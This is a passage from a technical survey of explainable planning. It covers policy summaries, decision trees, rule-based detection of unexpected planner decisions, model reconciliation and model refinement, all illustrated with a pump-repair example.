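Here q_f0 is the average value of the states without the feature, and p_f0 is their share of the group. q_f1 and p_f1 are the same quantities for the states with the feature.

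One of their examples is a small production problem. The agent has to make item 1, which uses up an item 3 and an item 4. Making item 3 also uses up an item 4. The agent can hold one of each item, and it never needs item 2. There are eight unfinished states, but four nodes can describe them:

| Items held | Action | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Neither 3 nor 4 | Make 4 | 4 |
| Only 4 | Make 3 | 3 |
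| Only 3 | Make 4 | 2 |
| Both 3 and 4 | Make 1 | 1 |

A reviewer who believed that the product needed item 2 would notice that it is missing.

Whether the graph has all four nodes depends on ε. The two nodes that make item 4 differ in value by 2, and the square root is at most 1/2, so the importance of item 3 is at most 1. Topin and Veloso set ε to 1 in their experiments, which would leave the two nodes merged. The merged node would have arrows to two different nodes, as if chance determined the next step. Topin and Veloso describe ε as a limit on the expected change in value when a feature changes, but under their formula the change can be twice ε or more.

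Topin and Veloso measured fidelity on random production problems with 15 items and 32,768 states. A graph built from 10% of the unfinished states correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time, and one built from 80% did so 98.7% of the time. They also used the graphs to predict the policy's actions several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently correct when each action had only one possible outcome. When outcomes were random, accuracy fell with each further step, because an arrow's probability is an average over states that may behave differently.

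The graphs stayed small as the number of states rose from 32 to about a billion, and the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. However, Topin and Veloso designed the test problems themselves and kept the expected solution length close to twice the number of items. They did not test whether people could find an error in a graph.

### Goals that every run passes through

*TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) summarizes a policy as a list of milestones, which is shorter than a graph. It addresses stochastic shortest path problems, which are MDPs where the agent starts in a known state and tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The milestones are policy landmarks, facts that become true in every run from the start to the goal. In the paper's example, a digital assistant plans a trip to the airport, with many branches for possible delays. The summary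 has five steps: the station, the airport shuttle stop, the airport, the gate and the plane.

To find landmarks without checking every run, the program turns the policy into a planning problem without chance:

1. List the states that the policy can reach.
2. For each one, create an artificial action that requires all the facts of that state. Its effect is to add every new fact that any outcome of the policy's real action could make true. It never removes a fact.
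3. Use an existing landmark finder to identify the facts that every plan in this artificial problem requires, and the order in which they must occur.

The artificial problem allows every run of the policy, along with some runs that the policy can't produce. Any fact that all its plans require must therefore occur in every real run, so the program reports only true landmarks. It can miss a landmark that is absent from one of the additional runs. With a larger version of the problem, which has a separate action for each outcome, the program would find them all.

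The summary leaves out whatever happens in only some runs. Suppose the pump owner's policy is to make a repair and buy a replacement only if the repair fails. The repair is a landmark, but the replacement is not, because only one run in ten includes it. The summary would be correct but would omit a possible bill of 40, along with all probabilities.

Fidelity here means that every listed landmark is true of the policy, but there is no measure of how much of the policy the list covers. In one benchmark, a driving problem with flat tyres, the policies averaged 3,973 reachable states and only 6.25 landmarks. None of these was a landmark of the problem itself, so other policies could have avoided them. In a block-stacking problem, the average policy had 8.8 landmarks, of which 5.2 were unavoidable. A reviewer who objects to an avoidable landmark can ask for a comparison with a policy that avoids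 it, whereas objecting to an unavoidable one means disputing the model.

Sreedharan and colleagues also tested whether people would choose landmarks when summarizing a policy themselves. Participants saw a policy and picked four facts from a list of 13, of which five or six were landmarks. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the policy. Among the remaining 41 participants, 76.2% of choices were landmarks, compared with the 38% to 46% expected from random picks. The study shows that landmarks resemble the summaries people would write, but participants didn't have to find a bad decision.

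### Small decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. For the pump model with part age and load, the only question needed is whether the part is old. If it is, the action is to replace the pump, and otherwise to repair it.

Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, distinguish between finding a tree for a given policy and finding the best policy that a small tree can express. In their slippery maze, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, meaning up to four questions before each action. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. Their program, dtPaynt, searches for such trees as follows:

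1. Start with the set of all trees of the chosen depth.
2. Compute the best policy whose action in each state is one that at least one tree in the set would choose.
3. If this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the set.
4. Otherwise, use a logic solver to check whether a single tree can represent the policy. If so, save that tree. If not, divide the set in two and repeat the process for each half.

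The problem is NP-hard, so the program usually runs out of time and returns the best tree it has found. It can also shrink an existing tree by replacing one part at a time, which is how it produced the first two results below. A value of 1 is optimal, and a value of 0 is equivalent to choosing actions at random.

| Model | States | Questions in original tree | Questions in smaller tree | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
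| Stations sharing a bus | 1.5 million | 236 | 22 | 0.99 |
| Consensus protocol | 23,000 | 841 | 452 | 0.99 |
| Pacman | 853,000 | 144 | 6 | 0.76 |

*dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the largest acceptable loss, ε. The program removes states that the policy never reaches and states where the choice makes no difference. It then fits a tree and computes the tree's exact value. If the loss is greater than ε, it simplifies less and tries again.

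In one example, a robot has to reach a repair site on a slippery hillside. The full tree has 33 nodes, counting both questions and actions, and removing irrelevant states reduces it to 21. If the user accepts a success probability up to 0.001 lower, five nodes are enough to describe a policy in which the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the end, and then down. With no loss allowed, 15 of the 38 benchmarks had trees of at most 15 nodes. With an allowed loss of ε = 0.01, 30 did, and 18 of those trees had a single node.

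A very small tree can indicate a problem with the objective. For one network protocol, an older program needed 1,317 nodes, while the new one recorded no decisions because the network reaches its target state with probability 1 under any schedule. If an engineer expected the schedule to matter, the objective may be missing something, such as how long the process takes.

### Agreement and value

How often a tree agrees with the policy is an incomplete measure of its fidelity because it ignores how much expected value each disagreement loses. Suppose that of 100 stalled pumps, 60 have a new part and a normal load, 30 a new part and a heavy load, 8 an old part and a normal load, and 2 an old part and a heavy load. The summary "always repair" matches the planner's decision for 90 pumps and loses an average of 1.52 in expected value per pump. The summary "repair only if the part is new and the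 load is normal" matches for only 70 pumps but loses an average of only 1.2, because replacing a pump that has a new part and a heavy load, instead of repairing it, loses only 4.

A formula in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026), a paper about running language models under high demand, weights each disagreement by its cost and by how often the state occurs. For rewards instead of costs, it is:

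$$L = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\big[\,Q(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q(s,T(s))\,\big]$$

T(s) is the tree's action and μ(s) is the occupancy frequency of state s. This is an estimate when there is more than one decision, because a tree that chooses different actions also reaches different states. *SPOT* (2025) makes the same point about fitting a tree to a fixed list of states and actions. Simulating the tree, or computing its exact value as Kinská and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

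Simplifying a policy can also hide errors in the model, because the program calculates the value loss from the model under review. "Always repair" loses only 2.3% of the expected value, so a program that allowed a 3% loss could drop the question about part age. But the 2.3% depends on the model's assumption that only 10 pumps in 100 are old. If that assumption is wrong, the reviewer may never see the branch where the error matters.

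A reviewer may also object to a decision that appears in a simplified tree but not in the planner's full policy. The robot's five-node tree has it go up in some states where the optimal policy goes right, and going up there risks sliding into an obstacle. The reviewer should check what the full policy does in those states before changing the model.

A tree that scores well may not be a faithful summary of the policy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* reports results for neural-network policies converted into trees with a maximum size of 1,024. On a simulated walking task, the average reward fell from 3,917 to 1,815. On Lunar Lander, it rose from 149 to 233, which suggests that the tree often acts differently from the policy it summarises.

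### Fitting an expert's rule to recorded decisions

Some planners never compute a whole policy. Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP) simulates possible futures from the current belief, chooses one action and starts again at the next step. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, therefore work from traces, which record the planner's beliefs and actions. An expert writes the form of a rule, and a program finds the numbers:

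1. The expert writes a rule template with unknown thresholds, such as "repair when the probability b of a worn bearing is at most x". He can also set requirements, such as x ≤ 0.6.
2. For each recorded decision, the program adds a condition. The rule must hold if the planner took the action, and must not hold if it took another.
3. Usually no thresholds satisfy every condition, so the program may break a condition at a cost of 1. A solver finds the thresholds with the lowest total cost, which is a MAX-SMT problem. If several choices are equally good, it picks the one closest to the recorded beliefs.
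4. For each decision that breaks the rule, the program generates random beliefs that satisfy the rule and finds the nearest one. If the distance is at least τ, it flags the decision as unexpected.

The program uses the Hellinger distance between two beliefs P and Q, which runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs that share no possible state:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{P_i}-\sqrt{Q_i}\big)^2}$$

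Suppose the planner repaired the pump when b was 0.10, 0.35, 0.48 and 0.80, and replaced it when b was 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The best threshold is x = 0.48, which leaves only the repair at 0.80 unexplained. That repair's distance from the rule is 0.24, so the program flags it if τ is 0.1.

The same example shows how the program can miss a model error. If the modeller forgot to include the flood, the planner repairs the pump whenever b is below about 0.49, although the correct limit is 0.16. The planner makes this mistake consistently, so a rule with x = 0.48 fits and the program flags none of the bad repairs. The expert can still notice that 0.48 is too high. If he had required x to be at most 0.2, the program would have flagged the repairs at 0.35 and 0.48.

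### A planner with a wrong setting

Mazzi and colleagues tested the method on Tiger, a standard problem in which an agent chooses between two doors. Opening the door that hides a treasure earns a reward of 10, and opening the door that hides a tiger brings a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1, but it hears the tiger at the wrong door 15% of the time. In the template, the agent listens while it is unsure and opens a door once its confidence reaches a threshold, which must be above 0.9.

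The researchers then deliberately set one of POMCP's parameters to wrong values. The parameter should equal the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, which is 110 in this problem. If it is too low, the planner may stop exploring alternatives too early and settle on a bad action. For each of three wrong values, the researchers generated 50 traces of 1,000 runs and used an exact solution of the problem to identify the wrong decisions.

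They compared the method with isolation forest, an anomaly detector that looks for unusual combinations of belief and action without an expert's rule. Average precision measures how well a method ranks the real errors above other decisions. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found, and is calculated at the best threshold for each method. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

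| Setting (correct: 110) | Wrong decisions | Average precision, rule | Average precision, forest | F1, rule | F1, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.986 | 0.057 | 0.979 | 0.020 |
| 65 | 2.0% | 0.999 | 0.539 | 0.999 | 0.771 |
| 40 | 23.7% | 0.987 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.437 |

Isolation forest raised many false alarms when errors were very rare. It also did badly when almost a quarter of the decisions were wrong, since it relies on anomalies being rare. The rule-based method took about 15 seconds per trace and isolation forest took less than a second, both much less than the 158 seconds POMCP took to produce the trace.

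One trace with the setting at 40 shows why the distance matters. Of its 2,659 decisions, 1,058 broke the fitted rule, but the program flagged only 637 of those. It passed over a decision to listen at a confidence of 0.8471, when the fitted limit was 0.8470, and flagged a decision to open a door at a confidence of 0.5.

These results are close to a best case. The optimal policy for Tiger has the same form as the template, so the expert had already supplied most of the answer. The researchers also appear to have used the test traces to choose the thresholds for the F1 scores, although average precision doesn't depend on those thresholds. They did not test the method with a badly designed template or with errors in the transition probabilities or rewards.

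Their other test was harder. A robot drives along a path whose segments may be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, and it earns more at higher speeds but risks collisions. With another wrong setting, the fitted rule was to drive at full speed if at least one of these conditions held:

- The probability of a clear segment is at least 0.910.
- The probability of a heavily obstructed segment is at most 0.013.
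- The probability of a clear segment is at least 0.838 and that of a lightly obstructed one is at least 0.132.

The rule failed to fit 33 of 3,500 decisions, and the program flagged four. In the most extreme case, the robot drove at full speed although it assigned almost equal probabilities to the segment's three conditions. No exact solution was available, so Mazzi and colleagues judged the flagged decisions by hand.

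The rule would also allow full speed in a segment that was almost certainly lightly obstructed, so the program could never flag that decision. The result depends on which decisions are in the trace. One of the four flagged beliefs also appears in a shorter trace of 350 decisions. The solver fitted a looser rule to that trace, so the distance fell from 0.139 to 0.029 and the program did not flag the belief.

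### What a flagged decision can mean

The flagged repair at b = 0.80 may be a planner error, caused for example by running too few simulations. The reviewer can check by rerunning the planner from the same belief with more simulations or a corrected setting. If the planner now recommends a replacement, the error was in the search and the model doesn't need to change.

The rule may also be incomplete. If the supplier had no new pumps that evening, a repair was the only option. The expert knows that the supplier's stock matters but left it out of the template, so he should add a condition for it and fit the rule again. In the robot problem, the template uses only the current segment, but the best speed also depends on its length and the time elapsed.

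The decision may also be sound for a reason the expert had not foreseen. Suppose the supplier was open late, so the owner could try a repair and, if it failed, still buy a new pump that night. Even with b at 0.80, this plan is worth about 67, compared with 58 for an immediate replacement. The expert should then revise his own opinion. Comparing the Q-values can reveal such a reason, but it may take further investigation to decide whether the expert or the model is wrong.

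This matters even more if the rule controls the planner. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) presents a follow-up method that uses experts' rules to block unexpected actions before the planner takes them. The method significantly improved performance in a standard problem and a robotics problem. However, a rule that blocked every repair above b = 0.48 would also block the late-night plan, losing about 9 in expected value each time. The expert should therefore review the flagged decisions before enforcing the rule.

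## Finding the source of a disagreement between planner and reviewer

When a mechanic rejects a planner's advice to repair a pump, either he or the planner may be wrong. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) gives two common reasons why a user may not understand a decision: he misunderstands the task, or he can't work out the consequences of the actions. Similarly, the planner's model may be mistaken, or its solver may compute the wrong action from a correct model.

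| What is wrong | Sign | Pump example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's model | He disputes an input, and the evidence supports the planner | He thinks a new pump costs 20, but it costs 40 | Tell him the difference |
| The reviewer's inference | He accepts every input and has nothing to add, but still expects another action | He thinks 98 good mornings in 100 must beat 81, whatever the price | Show him a simpler version of the problem |
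| The planner's model | He disputes an input or names something missing, and the evidence supports him | The workshop log covers only new pumps, and this one is old | Correct the model |
| The solver | His alternative has a higher value in the planner's own model | Value iteration stopped after two sweeps | Rerun or repair the solver |

A disagreement between the reviewer and the model doesn't show which of them is wrong. If the mechanic believes that a repair starts 70% of such pumps and the model uses 90%, a count of recent repairs to similar pumps might show which figure is right. Both can also be wrong, as when the model's repair figure is too high and the mechanic's price list is out of date.

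### Ruling out the solver

A program can sensibly test the solver first, because the test requires nothing from the reviewer except his preferred action. The program evaluates that action in the planner's model, whether or not the model is accurate. If the action has a higher value than the recommended one, the solver missed a better policy.

For example, if value iteration stops after two sweeps, the planner recommends Replace. If a mechanic would repair the pump instead, the mechanic's action is better even in the planner's own model, by 71 to 58. The error is therefore in the solver, and this disagreement is no reason to change the model.

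If the alternative has a lower value, the solver didn't cause this disagreement, although some third action may be better than both. Evaluating one policy is much easier than finding the best one, so the test is often practical even for models too large to solve exactly. When a program evaluates policies by simulation, it needs enough runs to distinguish values that are close together.

### Model reconciliation

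If the solver is sound, the reviewer may have a different model in mind. Model reconciliation explains a decision by telling the user where his model differs from the planner's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines it for classical planning, where every action has one certain outcome and the best plan is the one that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost.

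Their method starts with the planner's model M^R, the user's model M^H, and a plan π* that is optimal in M^R. An explanation is a set of changes to M^H, each of which replaces something in it with what M^R contains. The explanation is complete if the plan's cost in the changed model M̂ equals the cost of the cheapest plan in that model:

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

The user should then agree that no other plan is better. A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with the fewest changes.

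Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block to another place, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A user who knows neither requirement sees no reason for the tuck. Telling the user only that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify it.

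This explanation can stop working if the user learns more. If he finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso but still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, he would expect a separate action to lower the torso, and the robot's plan would look wrong again. A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this problem. It is the smallest explanation that remains valid whatever other differences the user discovers. For Fetch, it has two changes: tucking lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso.

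The program finds a minimally complete explanation by searching through possible models:

1. Start with the user's model and find its cheapest plan.
2. If the planner's plan is equally cheap, stop and print the changes made so far.
3. Otherwise, create a new model for each remaining difference by correcting that difference alone.
4. Repeat the test on these models, trying smaller sets of changes before larger ones.

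To find a monotonic explanation, the search starts from the planner's model instead and looks for the largest set of differences that the explanation can safely omit.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on four problems in each of three standard domains. They created the user's model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the planner's.

| Domain | Differences between models | Changes in a minimally complete explanation | Changes in a minimally monotonic explanation |
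|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 10 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Rover | 10 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

The search can be slow because it may have to solve a planning problem for every combination of differences. In a separate test on block stacking, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks. Its explanations for two logistics problems were incomplete, listing three changes when the exact search had shown that five were necessary.

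A program can't save time by listing only the differences that concern the actions in the plan, because the user's mistake may be about an alternative. The owner who thinks a new pump costs 20 may know everything about repairs. His mistake is about replacing the pump, which he values at 78, so no fact about repairs in the model will change his mind. The same approach can deal with a user who expects a plan when none exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) covers this case for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

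### When the planner's model is the mistaken one

Every change in a reconciliation moves the user's model towards the planner's. If the planner's model is wrong, reconciliation can replace a user's correct belief with an error.

Suppose a mechanic believes that a repair starts the pump 70% of the time and that a new pump costs 30. In his model, Repair is worth 53 and Replace 68. In the planner's model, these figures are 90% and 40 for the repair probability and the pump price. Correcting only the price in the mechanic's model would leave Replace ahead, 58 to 53, but correcting only the probability would put Repair ahead, 71 to 68. The smallest explanation is therefore that repairs work 90% of the time.

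But if this is an old pump, the mechanic's 70% is right and Replace is the better action. The program has treated his one accurate belief as an error and left his mistake about the price uncorrected. If he accepts the explanation, he and the planner will agree on the wrong action.

A reviewer looking for errors should therefore see every difference between the two models, including those that the shortest explanation leaves out. He can check each one against outside evidence, such as the workshop log or the supplier's price list. Chakraborti and colleagues recognise that the user might negotiate after an explanation, perhaps to update the planner's model. They also recognise that the process may have to consider several possible models when nobody knows the true one. They don't provide a method for handling the negotiation or the multiple models.

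The definition also requires the plan to be optimal in the planner's model. If a solver error produced a worse plan, the program may find no complete explanation, or may find one that fails once the user learns the remaining differences. This is another reason to test the solver first.

### Reconciliation without a known user model

The search above needs a complete copy of the user's model, which a program rarely has. The 2019 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues extends reconciliation to MDPs and then removes this requirement.

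In the MDP version, the two models may differ in their transition probabilities, rewards, discount factor and starting states. An explanation copies some of these from the planner's model to the user's. An explanation of a policy must make the whole policy optimal in the user's model. An explanation of behaviour the user has just watched only has to make each observed run reasonably likely under some optimal policy, which usually takes less information because the program can ignore situations that didn't occur.

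When the user's model is unknown, the program learns from other people with similar knowledge. It shows them some messages about the task and then some of the robot's movements, and they label each movement as understandable or not. From these labels, it trains a classifier L̂ that predicts whether a person who has read a set of messages M will understand a given movement. It then chooses the messages that minimise:

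$$C(M) + \alpha \sum_i \Big[1 - \hat{L}(\langle s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}\rangle, M)\Big]$$

C(M) is the cost of communicating the messages, and the sum counts the movements expected to still puzzle the user. The weight α sets how much extra reading is worthwhile to remove one puzzling movement.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with a simulated warehouse robot that takes fragile boxes to a station for inspection. They recruited 45 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave them the same background facts, and showed each person eight runs. They excluded seven people who found nothing puzzling in the first run, before any explanation. A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's labels scored 0.935 on average in cross-validation. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how many movements people found puzzling.

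The tree predicted that the program could justify the detour with one message, that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. The program wouldn't have to add that this box was fragile, because people could work that out. A search that copies parameters one by one would have included both facts.

The classifier predicts whether a message will stop people being puzzled, which doesn't depend on whether the message is true. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this and call the similarity between useful explanations and lies troubling. Someone checking a model is probably more likely to find an error in the movements that still puzzle experienced people after they have read every relevant message than in the ones they accept.

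### Explaining through a simpler model

A reviewer who agrees with every input may still be unable to work out the result. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) address this by giving the reviewer an easier problem whose answer also settles the original question. They describe the method for MDPs with goals and non-negative costs.

The program first turns the user's question into a limit on cost or on the probability of reaching the goal. If he asks why a journey can't take less than an hour, for example, it has to show that no policy takes less than an hour on average. It then simplifies the model in up to four ways:

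- **State abstraction** removes variables and merges outcomes that now look the same. It adds their probabilities and keeps the lowest of their costs.
- **Determinisation** turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action that always has that outcome, as if the user could choose his luck.
- **Decomposition** replaces the goal with an earlier milestone that every successful run must pass through.
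- **Local approximation** removes actions and facts that can't affect the answer, such as those the system can never reach.

All four simplifications are optimistic. They can make the best policy look faster or more likely to succeed than it is, but never worse. If the simplified problem has no policy that takes less than an hour, the original has none either. Sreedharan and colleagues call a simplification with this property sound. An optimistic model may also make an impossible result look possible, and then the program has to put some of the detail back.

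We can apply the same reasoning to the owner who thinks a more reliable pump must be the better choice. Even if new pumps never failed, a replacement would be worth only 100 − 40 = 60, which is less than the 71 for a repair, so he can see why Replace loses without averaging anything. The simplification has to favour the alternative. Assuming that every repair starts the pump would raise Repair to 80, but it wouldn't show that Repair is still better when repairs can fail.

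The final explanation consists of the limit, the simplified model and a "witness", an example of the limit's effect. In the paper's main example, a robot chef can't bake a cake because it has no whisk. The program leaves out the robot's movements and the chance of mistakes, shortens the task to making batter, and shows an attempt that fails at the mixing step.

Sreedharan and colleagues evaluated the method with 180 people, 30 in each of six groups. Participants read a conversation about why a trip to an airport couldn't take less than an hour, then chose from five ways to speed it up, two of which were correct. One group saw the full model, another saw a version with all four simplifications, and each of the other four saw a version with one simplification missing. The researchers excluded people who ran out of time or failed a question that checked whether they had read the instructions.

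| | All four simplifications | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of explanation (characters) | 1,493 | 4,596 |
| Participants counted | 27 | 21 |
| Participants with a correct answer | 22 | 18 |
| Average time for a correct answer | 238 seconds | 394 seconds |
| Satisfied with the explanation | 85% | 90% |

The simplified model clearly saved time, but the evidence that it improved understanding is much weaker. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the drop from 22 correct answers with the simplified model to 18 with the full model as drastic, but among the people they counted, the full-model group did slightly better (86% against 81%). Among everyone assigned to a group, the simplified-model group did better (73% against 60%). This may be the fairer comparison, because the longer text could have caused some people to run out of time, but the difference is only four people. The full-model group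 was the slowest but also the most satisfied.

Results from the other groups suggest that the simplifications help in different ways. Without local approximation, 24 of 27 people were correct, but they took 370 seconds on average. Without decomposition, people took 249 seconds, but only 17 of 24 were correct. Irrelevant actions may slow readers down, while a longer chain of steps may lead them to wrong answers.

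The framework assumes that both the solver and the original model are correct. A simplification can hide the input that a reviewer should question. The argument that 60 is less than 71 leaves out p. If p is really 0.7, Repair is worth 53 and the argument fails, but the owner can't see that from the two totals. A reviewer who still disagrees after following the simplified argument should ask which inputs produced the 71.

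### Changing the model until the expected action is best

A reviewer often knows what the planner should have done but can't say which input he disagrees with. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that needs only the actions he expected. The search changes the model of the environment until the agent takes those actions.

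In one example, a simulated taxi has to collect a passenger. An observer expects it to drive towards the passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The program removes the walls from the model and trains the taxi again, and the taxi still makes the detour. It then removes the rule that the taxi needs fuel. This time the taxi drives straight to the passenger, so the fuel rule accounts for the detour, which was a trip to a petrol station.

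The full procedure is:

1. The observer gives the expected action in one or more states.
2. A designer supplies a list of possible changes, called transforms. They include ignoring a variable, dropping a condition for an action, and assuming that an action always has its most likely outcome.
3. The program applies a transform, trains the agent in the changed environment, and compares its actions with the expected ones.
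4. If they don't match, the program tries other transforms and combinations, starting with those that change the model least.

Finkelstein and colleagues interpret the result as something the observer didn't know, such as the taxi's fuel rule. But it could also mean that the planner's model is wrong. If the owner has replaced the taxi with an electric one, the observer is right and the fuel rule is out of date. The search shows that the disagreement is about the fuel rule, but someone has to check the taxi to find out which model is correct.

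Replace could be the best action for the pump if a repair is less likely to work than the model assumes, if a replacement is cheaper, or if the model omits a possible flood. Each of these is a single change to the model, so they can't be ranked by the number of changes. There is also no natural way to compare a change in probability with a change in price, and the smallest change isn't necessarily the most likely error. It makes sense to check the price first, because that takes one phone call.

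Knowing which action the reviewer expects in a second case can narrow the list. He could say what he would do with an identical pump that waters a garden, where a stopped pump wouldn't cause a flood. If he would repair that one, he apparently accepts the model's repair rate and prices, and the dispute is about the damage in the cellar. If he would replace both pumps, the flood alone can't explain his choices.

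Finkelstein and colleagues tested the search in 12 simulated environments with several learning algorithms. Training a new agent for every combination of changes took so long that they also tried shortcuts, such as starting from the original policy and testing groups of changes together. In one environment, the exhaustive search took up to nine times as long as the fastest method. The fastest method was somewhat less accurate, but even in its worst case the agent's actions matched 84% of the expected ones.

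No people took part. The researchers generated the expected actions by solving a version of the problem with some information missing, so one of the available transforms could probably restore the match. A real reviewer may base an expectation on something the transforms don't cover, such as the sound of a worn bearing. The result also depends on how well each agent has learned, because an agent with too little training may fail to choose the expected action even in the right model. A planner that solves its model exactly doesn't have this problem.

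### Evidence from people who repaired an agent

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people could use explanations to diagnose and repair an agent's behaviour. The agent played a copy of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* It had learned on the original first level, and the researchers then designed a new level that made it fail in three places:

- It ran into an enemy when there were coins above it.
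- It tried to jump on an enemy, hit a platform overhead and died.
- It jumped in circles forever near a trapped enemy.

A user could pause the game and ask why the agent had chosen an action, or why it hadn't chosen another. The answer gave the features of the situation that mattered most, how safe the action was, and the agent's next goal. It also compared the results of the two actions. For a "why not" question, the program looked for a feature value that would have made the agent choose the user's action.

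To repair the behaviour, the user edited the same explanation by selecting the relevant features, a better action and a goal. The program trained the agent in a small environment that matched this description, then replaced its policy in similar situations. A repair took about 5 to 30 seconds to compute.

Thirteen students and staff members took part, none of them experts in reinforcement learning. Twelve got the agent to finish the level, and eight made all the changes they wanted. Fixing the three failures took 25 minutes on average. Nine preferred to ask only "why not" questions, which let them compare the agent's action with their own.

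These results show that non-experts can repair an agent with this system, but not that the explanations helped them. No group worked without explanations, and users could see the agent die on the screen and try other actions until it survived. The wording could also hide errors, because the program described any bad outcome with a probability of up to 10% as "impossible". On that scale, the program would also describe a one-in-ten chance that a repair fails to start the pump as "impossible".

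Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to find out what caused the failures. They trained eight new agents with adjusted rewards, which took between three and seven hours. Two of these agents still had all three failures, and the other six had only the first, running into the enemy below the coins. The researchers believe that an inaccurate transition model caused this failure and that badly specified rewards caused the other two. This is a reasonable guess, but another set of rewards might have fixed the first failure too, and retraining can change more than the rewards. They acknowledge that they need a better way to identify causes.

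A more direct test would be to plant a known error in a model, such as a wrong value of p, and ask reviewers to name the wrong input. Some reviewers would see explanations, and others would see only the recommendations. The test should also include correct models, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every planted error. Sukkerd's experiment with robot routes had a control group and correct cases, but the only planted errors were wrong priorities, and participants didn't have to say which priority was wrong.

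The Mario repairs changed the agent's policy but didn't correct its original model. A pump owner could do the same by adding a rule to replace every old pump while leaving p at 0.9. The planner would then give the right advice about those pumps tonight but still overestimate repairs in any decision the rule didn't cover, such as whether to keep a spare pump in stock.

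## Correcting transition probabilities from an expert's choices

To correct every decision that depends on p, someone has to change p itself. A mechanic may not know the right value, but he can usually say what he would do with a given pump. In model refinement, Khan turns such statements into constraints on the transition probabilities and then searches for a model that satisfies them.

Each statement becomes an expert constraint, which requires the expert's chosen action a* to be at least as good as any other action in state s:

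$$Q(s,a^*) \ge Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Khan assumes that the rewards and the discount factor are already correct. (Inverse reinforcement learning instead takes the transition probabilities as known and looks for the rewards.) If the mechanic prefers Replace only because a stopped pump would flood the cellar, the program will lower the success rate of repairs, even if that rate was accurate. A reviewer should therefore have some reason to suspect the probabilities before using this method.

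### Why the allowed region is not convex

For the pump, "replace it" means that pq can be at most 0.68, the threshold found earlier. The current model has pq = 0.81, which violates this constraint.

Many pairs (p, q) satisfy the constraint. One is (1, 0.68), where every repair starts the pump but only 68% of started pumps last until morning. Another is (0.68, 1). Their midpoint is (0.84, 0.84), whose product of 0.7056 makes repair worth 60.56. This is more than 58, so the midpoint violates the constraint. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the region of pairs that satisfy the constraint is not convex.

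Efficient methods for constrained optimisation usually depend on convexity, which ensures that a solution no small step can improve is the best one overall. Without convexity, it may only be the best one nearby. Averaging models can also change which action is best. If one mechanic believes the first pair and another believes the second, both would replace the pump, but repair is the best choice under the average of their models.

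The difficulty comes from multiplying unknown probabilities. For a problem with h further steps, the Q-value is:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_0,a_0) = R(s_0,a_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{h} \gamma^t \sum_{s_t} P(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\pi)\,R(s_t,\pi(s_t))$$

The probability of reaching s_t is a sum over all paths to that state, and each path contributes a product of t transition probabilities. The rewards are multiplied by these probabilities but never by each other, so the constraints on the rewards are linear when the probabilities are known and the policy is fixed.

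### Khan's alternating method

Khan's program looks for transition probabilities that make the expert's choices better than the alternatives by the largest possible gap δ:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\delta}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,a^*) \ge Q(s,a) + \delta$$

Here θ stands for all the transition probabilities, and the inequality applies to every state on which the expert has commented. If δ is zero or more, the model satisfies every constraint. The printed formula applies to every action a, but implementers should exclude a*, because comparing a* with itself would prevent δ from exceeding zero.

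The program changes only some of the probabilities at a time so that it never has to multiply one unknown by another. Khan designed it for recommender problems such as diagnosis and course advising, where each action adds one result to the record and repeating an action changes nothing. The states therefore form levels by the number of results in the record. A run passes through each level only once, so each path uses at most one probability from each level. When the program changes one level and holds the others fixed, every Q-value is a constant plus a weighted sum of that level's probabilities. For example, with q fixed at 0.9, Repair is worth 90p − 10.

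The full procedure is:

1. Choose random values for all the transition probabilities.
2. Take one level. Compute the values of the states after it, then work backwards to find how much each probability in the level contributes to the Q-values in the constraints.
3. Solve a linear program that chooses the level's probabilities to maximise δ. They must be non-negative, and those for each state and action must add up to 1.
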